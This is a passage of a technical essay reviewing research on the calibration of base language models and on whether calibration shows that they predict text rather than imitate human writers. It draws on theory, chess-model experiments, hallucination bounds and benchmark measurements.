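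Temperature scaling, a standard repair for poor calibration, also fits the theory. It divides a network's raw output scores by a single number, which an engineer chooses to minimise log loss on images kept out of training. This lowers the loss and improves calibration without changing which class scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. The improvement from such a simple adjustment shows that the networks were not locally loss-optimal on new data.

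Base models are usually trained differently. Błasiok and colleagues note that many large language models pass over their data only once, so their training loss is close to their loss on unseen text. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of classifiers cared about classification errors and often kept training. If this explanation is right, a language model trained for many passes over a small collection of text should also become overconfident. The 2017 result also does not apply to all image classifiers, since Błasiok and colleagues describe more recent ones as surprisingly well calibrated.

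### Long outputs

Low log loss gives a weaker guarantee of calibration for long texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares a model's log loss on human text with the entropy of the text it generates, which measures the model's uncertainty about its own text. The two should be equal. The paper reports an earlier finding that they agree for the first tokens, but that the entropy then rises as the text gets longer. It attributes this rise to errors that accumulate as the model continues from its own output. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* derives a worst-case limit on the mismatch that grows faster than the length of the text.

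This mismatch also means that the loss could be lower. Suppose we raised the model's probability for every whole text to a power slightly above one, then rescaled the probabilities to sum to one. As the power rose from one, the loss would initially change at a rate equal to the log loss minus the entropy, so when the entropy is too high, this sharpening would lower the loss. But to sharpen whole texts while writing one token at a time, a model would need an estimate of how uncertain the rest of each text was going to be. That is harder than predicting a one-word answer, so the failure on long texts is consistent with the condition in Theorem 10. Evidence of calibration on short answers therefore should not be extended to essays.

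### Calibration without good prediction, and without text

A model that gives 25% to each option in a four-way multiple-choice test can be perfectly calibrated without reading the questions, much like the classifier that answers "cat" to every picture. Such forecasts can have a higher log loss than miscalibrated ones because they don't separate likely answers from unlikely ones. Someone who gave 71.5% to each of the 400 quiz answers above would be perfectly calibrated, with a log loss of 0.598. The miscalibrated model in the table has a loss of 0.565, so it is the better predictor.

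Calibration is also not specific to log loss or to text. The equivalence between calibration and local loss optimality holds for proper losses in general, though the approximate version requires some mild technical conditions. A language model trained with the Brier score should therefore be calibrated too, and so should a network trained with a proper loss to forecast rain from satellite images. Nakkiran and colleagues expect certain weak forms of calibration even in normalising flows, which are generative models of continuous data that also learn by maximising likelihood.

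A model's calibration need not come from the objective that taught it to answer questions, since an engineer can improve it afterwards by temperature scaling. Nakkiran and colleagues do not predict that models trained by reinforcement learning will be calibrated, but they say that their theory does not rule it out. Theorem 7 applies to a model as it is now, whatever its history. To attribute a model's calibration to pretraining on text, one has to know that nobody recalibrated the model afterwards and that no other part of its training would have had the same effect.

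## What an imitator of human writers would show on the same test

The inference from calibration assumes that a system that imitates human judgement would also reproduce its miscalibration. Whether this is true depends on what the system imitates. It could continue texts as the whole population of writers would, copy one writer, repeat the confidence that people report, or copy the share of people who give each answer. These imitators would get different results on a calibration test, and the first would do as well as any predictor could.

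### Imitating everyone's text

A population sampler continues each text with the same frequencies as the population of writers. If 62% of the texts that reach a certain point go on with "however", it gives "however" a probability of 62%. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, describe such a system formally. They assume that *k* writers, whom they call experts, produce the data and that each input *x* goes to one of them at random. The distribution of continuations *y* is then the average over the writers:

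f̄(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) Σ fᵢ(*y* | *x*)

Here fᵢ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that writer *i* continues *x* with *y*. A learner with unlimited data and no limit on what it can represent minimises log loss by outputting exactly this average.

The population sampler is therefore the same system as the ideal predictor, so neither calibration tests nor log loss can distinguish them. Its text calibration is perfect, and its truth calibration depends on how far the texts agree with the facts. If "imitator" means a population sampler, the premise is false. This also explains how Kadavath and colleagues could call pretraining a form of human imitation and report good calibration in the same paper.

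The population sampler does reproduce human overconfidence in what it writes. If 30% of writers put "definitely" before a wrong answer, 30% of its samples do the same. A test of its token probabilities would not count this as an error, because 30% is the correct frequency.

### Imitating one writer

Suppose a system copies a single writer who is right on 70% of two-option questions. If the writer's mistakes are settled beliefs, the writer answers a given question the same way every time, so the copy assigns that answer a probability of 100%. Only 70% of these answers are right, so the copy is overconfident by 30 points. It also fits other people's texts badly, because it assigns zero probability to the answers of anyone who disagrees with the writer.

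If the writer's mistakes are random slips, the imitator is underconfident instead. Suppose a writer knows every answer but slips 30% of the time on each question. An imitator of that writer gives each right answer a probability of 70%. Its top answer is always right, so it is underconfident by 30 points. Copying one writer therefore produces overconfidence only when the writer has stable false beliefs.

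### Imitating people's confidence

A system could instead give each answer the probability that a typical person would state for it. Suppose people who say they are 90% sure are right 75% of the time (an invented figure). The system gives those answers 90% and is overconfident by 15 points. The premise that an imitator would be as miscalibrated as people is true of this system, because it copies their stated confidence by design.

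An imitator's text calibration would probably be poor too. A person who is 90% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia is judging whether that is true, not how many texts say so. If the share of texts that say so isn't 90%, a model that used 90% as its token probability would have a higher log loss than one that used the actual share. Good calibration in base models is therefore evidence against their token probabilities being copies of human confidence.

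### Imitating the crowd's answers

The last imitator, the crowd imitator, assigns each answer a probability equal to the share of people who would give it. It counts people instead of texts, so it differs from the population sampler when some people write more than others. If 20% of people know a rule of tax law and they write 95% of the texts about it, the crowd imitator assigns the rule a probability of 20% and the population sampler assigns it 95%.

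Suppose that everyone writes equally often, that each question has two options and that each writer is independently right 70% of the time. With many writers, about 70% of them choose the right option, so the imitator gives it a probability of about 70%. But the majority is right on 92% of questions with 11 writers, and with 101 it is wrong on only about one question in 77,000. With 101 writers, the imitator is therefore underconfident by almost 30 points.

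Now suppose the writers' errors are not independent and 40% of these 70% majorities share a misconception. The imitator still assigns 70% to its top answer, but that answer is right only 60% of the time, so the imitator is overconfident by 10 percentage points. Its top answer is still right more often than an individual writer in this population, who is right 54% of the time.

If 30% of the majorities were wrong, the imitator would be perfectly calibrated to the truth, but only by coincidence. To be calibrated at every level, it would also need 10% of the 90% majorities and 40% of the 60% majorities to be wrong. Copying shares does not make majorities wrong at these rates. The imitator's text calibration is perfect in all these cases, because everyone writes equally often.

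Underconfidence can be greater when there are many ways to be wrong. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) considers a corpus in which half the texts give the correct answer and the other half are split evenly among *N* errors. A model that reproduces these frequencies assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.5/*N* to each error. With five errors, the correct answer gets 50% and each error gets 10%, although half the texts are wrong. The paper therefore uses a measure that this splitting cannot inflate. On that measure, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct answer to random errors 59.0% of the time, while smaller models did no better than chance on the main corpus. None of the models preferred the correct answer when the errors in the main corpora followed a coherent false rule.

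| System | Text calibration | Truth calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor | Perfect | Good where the texts are reliable |
| Population sampler | Perfect | Identical to the ideal predictor's |
| Copy of one writer | Poor on other people's texts | Overconfident if the errors are settled beliefs, underconfident if they are random slips |
| Copy of people's confidence | No reason to expect it | The same miscalibration as people |
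| Copy of the crowd's answers | Perfect if everyone writes equally often | Underconfident if errors are independent, overconfident if enough of them are shared |

### Answer keys and reference works

In the crowd example, a probability of 70% is a sign that writers disagree. A model can also give 70% when the writers all agree, because it lacks the information to determine what they agree on.

Suppose a corpus contains thousands of two-option exam questions, each printed with its correct answer. A model cannot solve the questions, but some feature of the wording points to the right option 70% of the time. The model minimizes its log loss by assigning a 70% probability to the option the wording points to, which matches both how often that option is printed as the answer and how often it is correct.

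The people who wrote the answer keys printed the right letter every time, and none of them had to be calibrated or even express a degree of confidence. The model's figure of 70% measures how much it can infer from the question, not any person's confidence or the share of people who gave that answer. A population sampler with complete information would assign the printed letter a probability of 100%.

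Encyclopedias, textbooks and corrected articles could have the same effect on other factual questions, even if they contain some errors. If 2% of the printed answers are wrong, scoring the model against them instead of the truth changes its average accuracy by at most two percentage points. The explanation fails where most texts repeat an error, as with popular misconceptions.

People tend to write more about subjects they know, and reference works are an extreme case. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting benefit to a model trained on their writing skill selection. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each know everything about their own field and guess at random on two-option questions about the other's. Each gets 75% on a test that covers both fields equally. If each writes 90% of the texts about their own field, 95% of the answers in the corpus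 are right. A model can then outperform both writers just by sampling from the distribution of the text. Under the paper's two-writer theorem, this requires that, across questions, the writer who is more likely to have written the text also tends to be the better one on that question.

Abreu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on paragraphs that simulated authors wrote about fictional people and places. Each author knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. When there were enough authors and each wrote mostly about familiar subjects, the model answered almost every question correctly.

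This kind of selection brings the text closer to the truth and so reduces the crowd's underconfidence. If the lawyer and the doctor wrote equally about both fields, the right answer would have an average share of 75%. If the person who knows the field writes 90% of the texts about it, the share is 95%. The most common answer is right in both cases, so the gap between its share and its accuracy falls from 25 points to 5.

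### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model trained only to imitate people can perform better than they do. They trained models with 50 million parameters on records of human chess games from the website Lichess, excluding games by players above a certain rating. ChessFormer 1000, for example, was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000. The models learned to predict the next characters of the game record and weren't given the players' ratings.

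The result depended on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1, the program draws moves from the model's distribution unchanged, and near 0 it almost always plays the most probable move. At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. ChessFormer 1500 did not play better than the players in its data.

The improvement comes from the same majority vote as in the crowd example. Weak players often make different mistakes in the same position, while many of them choose the same good move, so choosing the most probable move removes most of the individual blunders. By a measure based on the chess engine Stockfish, the lower temperature raised ChessFormer 1000's average chance of winning by about 2 percentage points, with much larger gains in a few positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ChessFormer 1500 did not improve because stronger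 players' moves are less varied. In their data, moves in common positions did vary less when the rating limit was higher.

They also prove that under their assumptions the model cannot beat the best expert at a temperature of 1, because its distribution is then the average of the experts' distributions and its expected score is the average of their scores. This limit doesn't apply to the skill selection example because that example drops the assumption that every expert is equally likely to write about every input.

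The chess result shows that when a model is more accurate than its sources, that is not evidence against imitation. It does not test calibration, but another experiment by Abreu and colleagues suggests what to expect if the crowd account is right. They simulated 100 authors, each of whom knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent errors on the rest. The model's most probable answer was right more than 80% of the time. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the simulated authors' own.

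Accuracy at a temperature of 1 equals the average probability the model gives to the right answer. If that was about 20% here, the model's confidence in its correct top answers averaged at most 25%. Its top answers would have been right over 80% of the time, so it would have been severely underconfident. If base models got their accuracy on facts mainly by averaging out independent errors, their token probabilities should show similar underconfidence. Good truth calibration would fit answer keys and skill selection better.

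### Guessing what the writer knew

Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, argues that imitation produces badly calibrated behaviour when the imitator knows less than the person it imitates. Behaviour cloning trains a model to maximise the likelihood of what human demonstrators did, or equivalently to minimise log loss on their actions. In Gao's view, prompting GPT-3 to act as an agent is a large-scale version of this.

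Suppose the demonstrator has observed a fact *z* that the model cannot see. To match the demonstrations, the model has to average over the possible values of *z*:

P(action | what the model sees) = Σ P(*z* | what the model sees) × P(action | what the model sees, *z*)

Drawing an action from this sum is equivalent to guessing a value for *z* and then acting like a person who had observed it. For example, a doctor who has read a patient's chart might write "No allergies, so I prescribed penicillin." If one patient in ten is allergic, a model without the chart writes that there are no allergies nine times in ten and mentions an allergy one time in ten. Either way, it writes as if it had seen the chart. Doctors who have just read a chart rarely write that they need to check it, so the model rarely writes that either.

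Gao adds that the model gives no sign that anything is missing. Conversely, a model that knows more than the demonstrator will collect information it does not need, because the demonstrator needed it. A difference in ability is enough to cause either problem. For example, a model will use a calculator too seldom if it is worse than the demonstrator at mental arithmetic, and too often if it is better.

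From this, Gao concludes that behaviour cloning does not reward calibration. This is compatible with the mathematics of log loss, because the two claims concern different things. Log loss rewards a correct distribution over the guesses, and in the medical example the probabilities of 90% and 10% are calibrated to the text. Gao objects to how the model acts on each guess, which is suited to someone with more information. Log loss does nothing to make the individual guesses sound tentative.

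### Birthdays that appear only once

The same mechanism can produce errors that no human writer made. Kalai and colleagues use the example of birthdays, which follow no pattern that would let a model work out a date it has not seen. They assume that every birthday in the training text is correct. A model that reproduced the text's distribution exactly would then make no errors, but real models do not reproduce it exactly.

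Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern people whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is then 20%. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate how often the next mention will concern someone new. If many people's birthdays appear only once in the text, many others probably don't appear at all. So for about 20% of new mentions, the model has no information and can only guess, and with 365 possible dates, nearly all its guesses are wrong.

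Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *N* is the number of training examples and δ is the gap in text calibration from the rescaling argument. For birthdays there are 364 wrong answers, so the second term is about half a percentage point. The third is about 1.5 points for a hundred million examples, but nearly 12 points for a million. With a singleton rate of 20%, a hundred million examples and perfect calibration in this sense, the model must make errors on at least about 18% of birthday questions. They also show that a calibrated learner can keep its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best that calibration allows.

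A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would no longer match the text. Biographers have usually looked up the birthdays they write about, so biographies seldom say that the date is unknown. A text-calibrated model has to state dates about as often as biographers do, even for people about whom it has no information. As in Gao's argument, the model reproduces the rate at which informed people admit ignorance.

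The model's uncertainty then shows only in the spread of its answers. Suppose it gives each of the 365 possible birthdays the same probability, about 0.27%. Over many such people, each date is right about once in 365 times, so the distribution is calibrated. Yet each sample is an unhedged statement such as "She was born on 15 June", and a reader would have to compare many samples to see that the model is guessing. When Kalai and colleagues asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong. DeepSeek-V3 is a post-trained model, so the example illustrates the behaviour but doesn't test the theorem about base models.

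Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They first trained models that choose each item based only on the previous one, using 10,000 statements about films. As the share of singletons rose from 0 to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. Error rates below the singleton rate are compatible with the theorem because the models also became less calibrated as singletons increased.

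Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies and deliberately made them miscalibrated by repeating some examples. In one model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by about 40%. But in two versions of GPT-2, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. The results support a link between singletons and errors, but they do not show that making a model less calibrated reliably makes it more truthful.

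A base model can therefore state a false birthday without copying a human mistake. The error can come from a model that matches human text as closely as its information allows, as both the ideal predictor and the population sampler do when they have the same limited data.

### Is predicting writers harder than being one?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky argues that the training task demands more than human ability. One of his examples is a web page that lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The page's author can start with the primes and multiply them, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict the primes. In another example, a person can make up any nonsense word, but the model has to give a high probability to the one the person chooses.

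Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. He compares the model to an actress who plays a character by working out which errors the character will make. Her performance contains those errors, but she may make far fewer herself. He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human and that it would be surprising if GPTs solved it by thinking as humans do.

These examples show why a predictor needs calibrated probabilities even when the writer does not. Whoever wrote the list of primes knows the next number. A model that cannot factor the product has to spread its probability over the possible digits, and its loss is lower if that spread matches how often each digit is right. This explains what training rewards, but it doesn't establish how a model with limited resources will respond.

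The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made this objection in a comment the day after the essay appeared. He agreed that predicting internet text does not stop being useful at the human level, but rejected the claim that the task is harder than being human. He argued that human brains also try to predict their sensory inputs, and that doing so perfectly would be about as hard as predicting all text perfectly. In his view, people and GPTs differ in the data they predict, their architecture and their limits, so we can learn little about how either one thinks by comparing the ideal forms of their tasks.

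Kulveit also challenged the example of the actress by dividing human errors into systematic and random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that produced it, which amounts to imitating the writer. Predicting a random error exactly would be like predicting lottery numbers, so attempting it would be a poor use of a model's limited computing power. The model can still give the error a probability that matches its frequency.

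Yudkowsky replied in the comments on LessWrong that he had been answering people who think a model trained on human text cannot become smarter than that text. The chess results support him, at least on a small scale, since two of the models outplayed everyone in their training data. The results do not show that the models worked in an unhuman way, because a majority vote among human moves explains the improvement. In a later exchange, Kulveit said he accepted the broad conclusion and objected only to the step that compares the difficulty of the two tasks.

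Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that GPT is best thought of as a predictor, but asked whether it does its most useful thinking to predict what a person would say, or does that thinking by predicting what a person would say. A model might forecast the outcome of a news story directly, or it might predict how a person would reason about the story and use that person's conclusion. In the second case, part of its ability would come from copying steps of human thought. Suppose a model emulated ten writers internally and gave "Canberra" a probability of 70% because seven of them chose it. It would get the same calibration score as a model that arrived at 70% without representing any writer.

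## Measured calibration of base models on short answers

Of the imitators in the previous section, only the population sampler would always match the ideal predictor on a calibration test. Most base models measured since 2022 are close to calibrated on short answers, but an influential early study found poor calibration.

### Scoring the full wording of an answer

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested GPT-2, BART and T5 on question answering and concluded that their probabilities were poorly calibrated. GPT-2 is a base model in the sense used here. BART and T5 were trained on a related task, restoring missing or damaged text, also with log loss. The researchers gave each model a question with its options, computed the probability of each option's full wording, and rescaled these probabilities to add up to one. The figures below are averages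 over several multiple-choice tests. UnifiedQA is a version of T5 that other researchers trained further on questions and answers.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.7 billion | 27.2% | 0.244 |
| BART | 0.4 billion | 29.5% | 0.225 |
| T5 | 3 billion | 31.3% | 0.231 |
| T5 | 11 billion | 35.9% | 0.206 |
| UnifiedQA | 3 billion | 76.9% | 0.095 |
| UnifiedQA | 11 billion | 81.6% | 0.067 |

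On a harder set of exam questions, now usually called MMLU, the smaller T5 got 26.8% right. The questions have four options, so it barely beat random guessing, yet most of its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Its ECE was 0.248. Jiang and colleagues count every option in their ECE, including those the model didn't choose, so a model that gave a probability of 1 to an option picked at random, and 0 to the rest, would score 0.375.

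This result doesn't fit any of the imitators well, because a copy of someone who understood the questions would get more than a quarter of them right. It doesn't fit the ideal predictor either, because a model that can't tell the options apart would have a much lower log loss if it gave each one a probability of 25%. The premise that base models are calibrated was therefore false for these models on this test.

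Part of the calibration error came from scoring the exact wording of answers. In one example, the correct answer, "devoted", got a probability of 0.04, while the paraphrase "dedicated" got 0.94. The probability of an exact string depends both on whether the answer is right and on whether a writer would phrase it that way. When the researchers added up the probabilities of several paraphrases, the ECE of a further-tuned UnifiedQA on MMLU fell from 0.144 to 0.122. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.075, so overconfidence explained more of the error than wording did.

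One of their comparisons also bears on whether log loss has a special role in calibration. UnifiedQA had already been trained with log loss on the wording of the right answer. Further training with log loss across the options lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's ECE on the main tests from 0.095 to 0.065. Using a margin loss instead, which only requires the right option to score well above the others, lowered it to 0.057. A margin loss is not a proper scoring rule, so a low ECE alone doesn't show that a model was trained with a proper scoring rule.

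### Lettered options

Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, got much better results from four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They labeled the options in the prompt (A), (B), (C) and so on, ended it with "Answer:", and measured the probability the model gave each letter. In this format, their largest models were well calibrated on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large collection of tests. These models were also well calibrated on MMLU, the reading test QuALITY, and LogiQA, a set of logic problems that language models found difficult.

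The lettered format removes the problem of wording because the model sees the options before it answers, and each option corresponds to a single token. Kadavath and colleagues found worse calibration with BIG Bench's default format, in which the answers are usually longer than one token.

Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and five solved examples in the prompt improved it further, though it was usually good even without examples. Accuracy and calibration had no noticeable correlation across the BIG Bench tasks, so a model could do badly on a task and still give probabilities that matched its success rate.

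These results are evidence against the view that a base model copies one writer with settled beliefs, because such a copy would be very overconfident on a hard test. They are weaker evidence against the view that it copies the crowd's answers. That kind of copy would be underconfident if test-takers made independent errors. Shared errors could cancel this underconfidence on one test, but it would be surprising if they did so at every level of confidence on reading, logic and general knowledge.

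The population sampler passes this test because exam questions on the internet often come with an answer key. Whether the results count against the idea that models copy people's confidence depends on how overconfident people are on questions like these, which the studies of people address.

### "None of the above" and true-or-false questions

Calibration got much worse when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". On MMLU, the new option was correct whenever the one it replaced had been. The models chose it too rarely, which also reduced their accuracy. Even the 52-billion-parameter model had this bias, and neither five nor twenty solved examples removed it.

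Kadavath and colleagues point out that an ordinary multiple-choice question only requires a model to compare the options. To choose "none of the above", it has to judge that each of the others is wrong. Another possible explanation is that "none of the above" is correct less often in ordinary exams than in the altered test, so the models' probabilities might suit ordinary exam text but not these questions. That would explain the results when the prompts contained no examples, but an ideal predictor should have been able to tell from twenty examples that the option was often correct. The failure is therefore evidence against the claim that these models use all the information in their prompts, but it doesn't particularly support any of the imitators.

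The models did better when they judged one answer at a time. The researchers paired each question with its correct answer and, separately, with a random wrong one, then asked the models whether the proposed answer was (A) true or (B) false. The largest model was well calibrated on BIG Bench except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. Such a model can therefore judge an answer without seeing the alternatives, which makes a general inability to recognise wrong answers a less likely explanation for the difficulty with "none of the above".

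### Popular misconceptions as options

*TruthfulQA* asks questions that people often answer falsely in writing, so the likely answer and the true one should often differ. Kadavath and colleagues nevertheless found that their large models were well calibrated on it when choosing among lettered options. They also saw no sign that larger models did worse, whereas larger versions of GPT-3 had done worse when Lin and colleagues had them write their answers freely.

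The format probably matters because it changes which text the model has to predict. After a casual question about cracking one's knuckles, many writers would mention arthritis. A numbered list of options followed by "Answer:" looks like an exam, and exam writers usually print the true answer even if most people would get it wrong. A model can therefore be calibrated to the text in both settings but to the truth only in the exam.

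So the result doesn't show that base models favour truth over text. It is evidence against the view that they copy the crowd's answers on any question where most people hold the misconception, because a model that did so would give the false option a high probability in either format. As before, the result is consistent with a population sampler that takes the whole prompt into account and samples from exams rather than casual conversation.

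In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, got only 22.4% of *TruthfulQA* questions right even though it saw the answer options. Guessing would give about 26%. Nakkiran and colleagues expect *TruthfulQA* to be an exception to their theory but did not test models on it.

### Open questions with short answers

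Nakkiran and colleagues extended the measurements from letters to short answers in the model's own words. They ran more than 650 evaluations on base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. More than two dozen of the models were base models. (Gemini appears in the paper's main text, but the list of models instead includes Gemma, Google's family of openly available models.)

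The questions came from four datasets. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and SimpleQA contains factual questions that its makers chose because they were hard for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, and OpenMathInstruct-2 consists mostly of competition-level mathematics problems.

1. Take up to 10,000 questions from a dataset, and put five other questions with their correct answers before each one.
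2. Sample 50 answers from the model at a temperature of 1.
3. Reduce each answer to its core. For short answers in mathematics, a simple program extracts the number. For trivia and for full sentences, another language model extracts the answer, and in the non-mathematical datasets it also groups answers that mean the same.
4. Take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence, and check whether that group's answer matches the answer key.

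If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model's confidence is measured as 70%. This share estimates the model's true probability with a standard error of up to about seven percentage points. Taking the largest group also biases the estimate upwards. If a model gave 25 answers a probability of 4% each, the largest group in 50 samples would usually have a share of 10% or more. The method therefore tends to make a model look somewhat overconfident on questions it can't answer.

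Despite this bias, nearly all the base models were well calibrated on all four datasets when they answered directly. It made little difference whether the prompt asked for a word or number alone or for a complete sentence. These are some of the calibration errors on OpenMathInstruct-2, measured with the smoothed version of ECE:

| Base model | Answer alone | Full sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.017 |
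| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.026 | 0.037 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.019 | 0.043 |

An error of 0.02 corresponds roughly to an average gap of two percentage points between confidence and accuracy. But the smoothing can hide errors that reverse direction within a few points of confidence, so the guarantee is weaker. Nakkiran and colleagues quote a bound under which a smoothed error of 0.02 guarantees only that the predictions lie within 0.07 of a perfectly calibrated set.

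A few models, especially from the Qwen family, wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt asked for the answer alone. On the mathematics datasets, the researchers therefore excluded any such answer longer than about 15 characters. This limits the test to direct answers, but it also means that the figures in the middle column don't cover everything the models wrote.

The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a base model copies one writer. If such a copy always gave the same answer to a question, its calibration error would equal its error rate. Nakkiran and colleagues draw this limit as a line on their charts of accuracy and calibration error, and the calibrated base models lie far below the line unless they are almost always right.

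The mathematics results are also strong evidence against the view that the model copies how often people give each answer. People rarely answer multi-step problems in writing without showing any working, so a model has little text from which to learn what share of people would guess each number. The text does contain finished solutions, most of them correct. As with answer keys, the model's uncertainty about which answer will appear in the text therefore explains a calibrated probability of 20% better than copying does.

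A crowd's answers are easier to imagine for trivia, but base models that answered directly did not show the underconfidence that independent errors would produce. Base models that reasoned step by step through mathematics problems did show it, as the next section describes.

### Correct examples in the prompt

Every prompt in these experiments with open questions contained five correct answers, which could affect the results in two ways. The examples show the model what form an answer should take, which makes the test fairer. They also indicate that the document's answers are correct. After five correct answers, a population sampler would give more probability to a sixth, and less to texts by people who don't know the subject.

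The experiments can't separate these effects, because Nakkiran and colleagues did not include prompts with wrong examples. If the five examples all gave popular but false answers, a system that predicts text should shift probability towards false answers, and its calibration to the truth should get worse. If its probabilities stayed calibrated to the truth, they would reflect something other than the expected continuation of the document.

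Kadavath and colleagues found fairly good calibration on multiple-choice questions with lettered options even when the prompt contained no examples, so correct examples are not necessary for it. The exam format may have some of the same effect as correct examples, because readers expect an exam's answer key to be right.

Another experiment shows the effect of examples more directly. The researchers asked a base model a question, showed it one of its own sampled answers, and asked whether that answer was true. They call the probability the model gave to the answer being true P(True). It was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% without examples, but reasonably well calibrated when the model was first shown twenty examples of judged answers.

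More examples improved calibration much more than they improved the model's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. This ability was measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. The model could therefore already tell many of its right answers from its wrong ones, and the examples mainly helped it assign suitable probabilities. One plausible reason is that judged examples show how often the proposed answers are right. If half of the examples are marked false, a model that predicts the next judgement has reason to give "false" a probability of about 50% before it considers the answer itself.

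Calibration measured with examples therefore depends partly on the prompt. This is equally consistent with the ideal predictor, which should use any information about how the text will continue, and with the population sampler. It counts against the idea that the model copies people's confidence by giving each answer the same figure regardless of the preceding text.

### Predicting calibration without an answer key

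Nakkiran and colleagues predict that a base model will be calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it generates one. To test this, they sampled 50 answers to each of a set of GSM8K questions from Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They kept only the final numbers and trained a copy of each model to produce those numbers directly from the question. They trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters, so if the copy matched the distribution of sampled answers, that would mean the distribution was easy for the model to learn.

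They then measured the KL divergence between the original model's answers and the adapted copy's predictions on 2,000 held-out questions. This is the adapted copy's log loss on the original model's answers minus the entropy of those answers, so it doesn't depend on which answers are correct.

Each of the five models answered in three styles (a number, a sentence, and step-by-step reasoning), which gave 15 cases. As the theory predicts, the cases with small gaps also had small calibration errors. Gaps and errors were both large in the step-by-step cases and in one direct-answer case, in which the smallest model answered in sentences.

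The correlation is weaker evidence than 15 separate cases might suggest, because much of it reflects a single difference between direct answers and step-by-step reasoning. Those two styles differ in more than how predictable the answer is. The small model that answered in sentences is more informative, because it was an exception to the usual calibration of direct answers and the probe identified it as one. All the cases also come from one model family and one dataset.

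Kadavath and colleagues had used a similar method for a different purpose. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained a model with log loss to predict the share that were right. This produced very well calibrated predictions on new trivia questions. On other tasks, such as writing code or completing a story, the predictions were often poorly calibrated, and mostly too low. Training on examples from all these tasks corrected the worst case.

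The estimate was about which questions that particular model could answer correctly, and the model's human-written training text could not have contained that information. Some calibrated probabilities therefore can't be copies of human judgements. But this model was then trained further on its own record of right and wrong answers, so the finding doesn't show that ordinary pretraining produces such estimates.

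### Does calibration improve with size?

Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated, while Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between a base model's accuracy and its calibration error on direct answers. The later study used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't publish how much data and computing power they used. Most of the models it tested with a billion parameters or fewer were still well calibrated.

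Some of the disagreement comes from different measurements. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies found calibration improving with model size on multiple-choice questions, and they limit their own finding to calibration over meanings. A lettered question, unlike an open one, requires a model to connect each letter with an option some distance back in the prompt. A small model may do this badly and fall back on a preference for certain letters.

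The later study also included five examples in every prompt, whereas the earlier one tested models with and without examples. If larger models need less help to recognise the format, the advantage of size should shrink once every model has examples. The later study also had little room for improvement, because the errors in the table above are already between 0.017 and 0.043. These explanations are compatible, and testing them would require running the same models on lettered and open versions of the same questions, with and without examples.

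Other evidence on size is mixed:

- In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, T5 with 11 billion parameters had a slightly lower ECE than T5 with 3 billion, though both were poorly calibrated.
- *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) cites several studies that found larger models better calibrated. Its own tests concern whether confidence estimates hold up when the language of a prompt or an answer varies, and there the improvement with size was mild and often inconsistent.
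- For long generated texts, *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* found that the mismatch between entropy and log loss shrinks very slowly with scale. At the rate it describes, a tenfold reduction would take ten billion times as much data.

ECE can fall because a model becomes more accurate, even if it gets no better at judging its uncertainty. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, the confidence that models wrote down was high at every size, and ECE fell because accuracy rose towards that confidence. The lettered tests used token probabilities, so the same explanation may not apply to them, but this result shows why trends in ECE have to be read together with accuracy.

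The small models matter most to the question of whether language models predict or imitate. A model with a billion parameters knows far less than the people who wrote its training text know collectively. If it copied their certainty about facts it had not learned, it would be very overconfident. Its calibration on direct answers shows that the spread of its answers matches its own knowledge, as it would for a predictor with limited information.

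### Results from 2026

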